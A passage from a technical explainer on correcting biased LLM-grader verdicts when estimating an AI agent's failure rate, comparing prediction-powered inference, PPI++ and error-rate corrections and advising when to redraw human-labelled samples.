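| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | ±4.4 points |
| PPI++ | 20% | ±3.8 points |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin of error, but that margin doesn't include the true rate. The correction removes the bias, but it is hardly more precise than using the 200 human verdicts alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction has an advantage with a grader this accurate only if the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven LLMs on preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to give the correction an advantage at any failure rate.

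Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human verdicts and uses the LLM to find out whether the sample was unusual:

estimate = people's failure rate in the sample + λ × (LLM's failure rate on all runs − LLM's failure rate in the sample)

If the LLM fails 29% of the sample but only 26% of all runs, the sample probably contains too many failures, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++, a later version, chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error. In this example, that λ is about 0.67, and the 200 human verdicts then give as much precision as about 420 would without the LLM.

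When several LLMs grade the same run, their grades aren't independent observations. Hossain and colleagues used ten LLMs and repeated samples of 100 pairs to compare two ways of testing whether one set of responses was better than another. On one type of question, 28% of samples showed a significant difference only when the researchers counted each LLM's vote separately.

If the agent changes but the grader's error rates stay the same, the error-rate formula remains accurate, while PPI++ needs a new random sample. Suppose a new version fails only 5% of its runs, so the grader flags 14%. The formula still gives the right answer, (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. PPI++ with the old sample would give 12%, because 20% of the runs in that sample failed.

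But a grader's error rates often do change with the agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to biology questions. Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-failure rate, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by far too much, at 14.9 points. When J is as low as 0.09, no correction is dependable, and the developer needs a better grader or more human verdicts.

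### When to repeat the check

Each new version of the agent requires a new random sample of its runs. Fiedler's two models show why, as does the trained agent that was a poor guide to repairs for its predecessor. If the new version fails less often, the sample also has to be larger.

**A new version of the grader** takes less work to check, because it can regrade runs from the current agent that people have already labelled. Changes to the prompt or to how the grader reads a run should get the same check. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a chat-based exam in which the deployed grader updated its assessment after each turn. When another LLM used the same rules to grade each of 40 finished conversations in one pass, it gave the same grade as the deployed grader in only 35% of cases. The deployed grader had awarded the top grade 20 times, and the one-pass grader awarded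 it twice. Repeating the test with the deployed grader's model showed that the difference came from the procedure, not the model.

**A new kind of task** can change the grader's error rates even if the agent and grader stay the same. In SURE, the review threshold set on the first assignment was too low for the single LLMs on later, more complex assignments, and many wrong scores went unreviewed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust for errors in an LLM's judgements of whether different reviewers' comments were similar. The researchers measured the LLM's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviewers and assumed that they also held when both reviewers were human, which they call plausible but untested. Grading a few dozen comparisons between human reviewers by hand would have tested this assumption.

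Between checks, a developer can watch how often the grader fails runs, how often graders disagree and how often a grader gives different verdicts on the same run. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to draw a new sample early. A steady rate of failing verdicts is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. If the agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 10% while the grader's false-failure rate rises from 10% to 19%, the grader will still fail 26% of runs.
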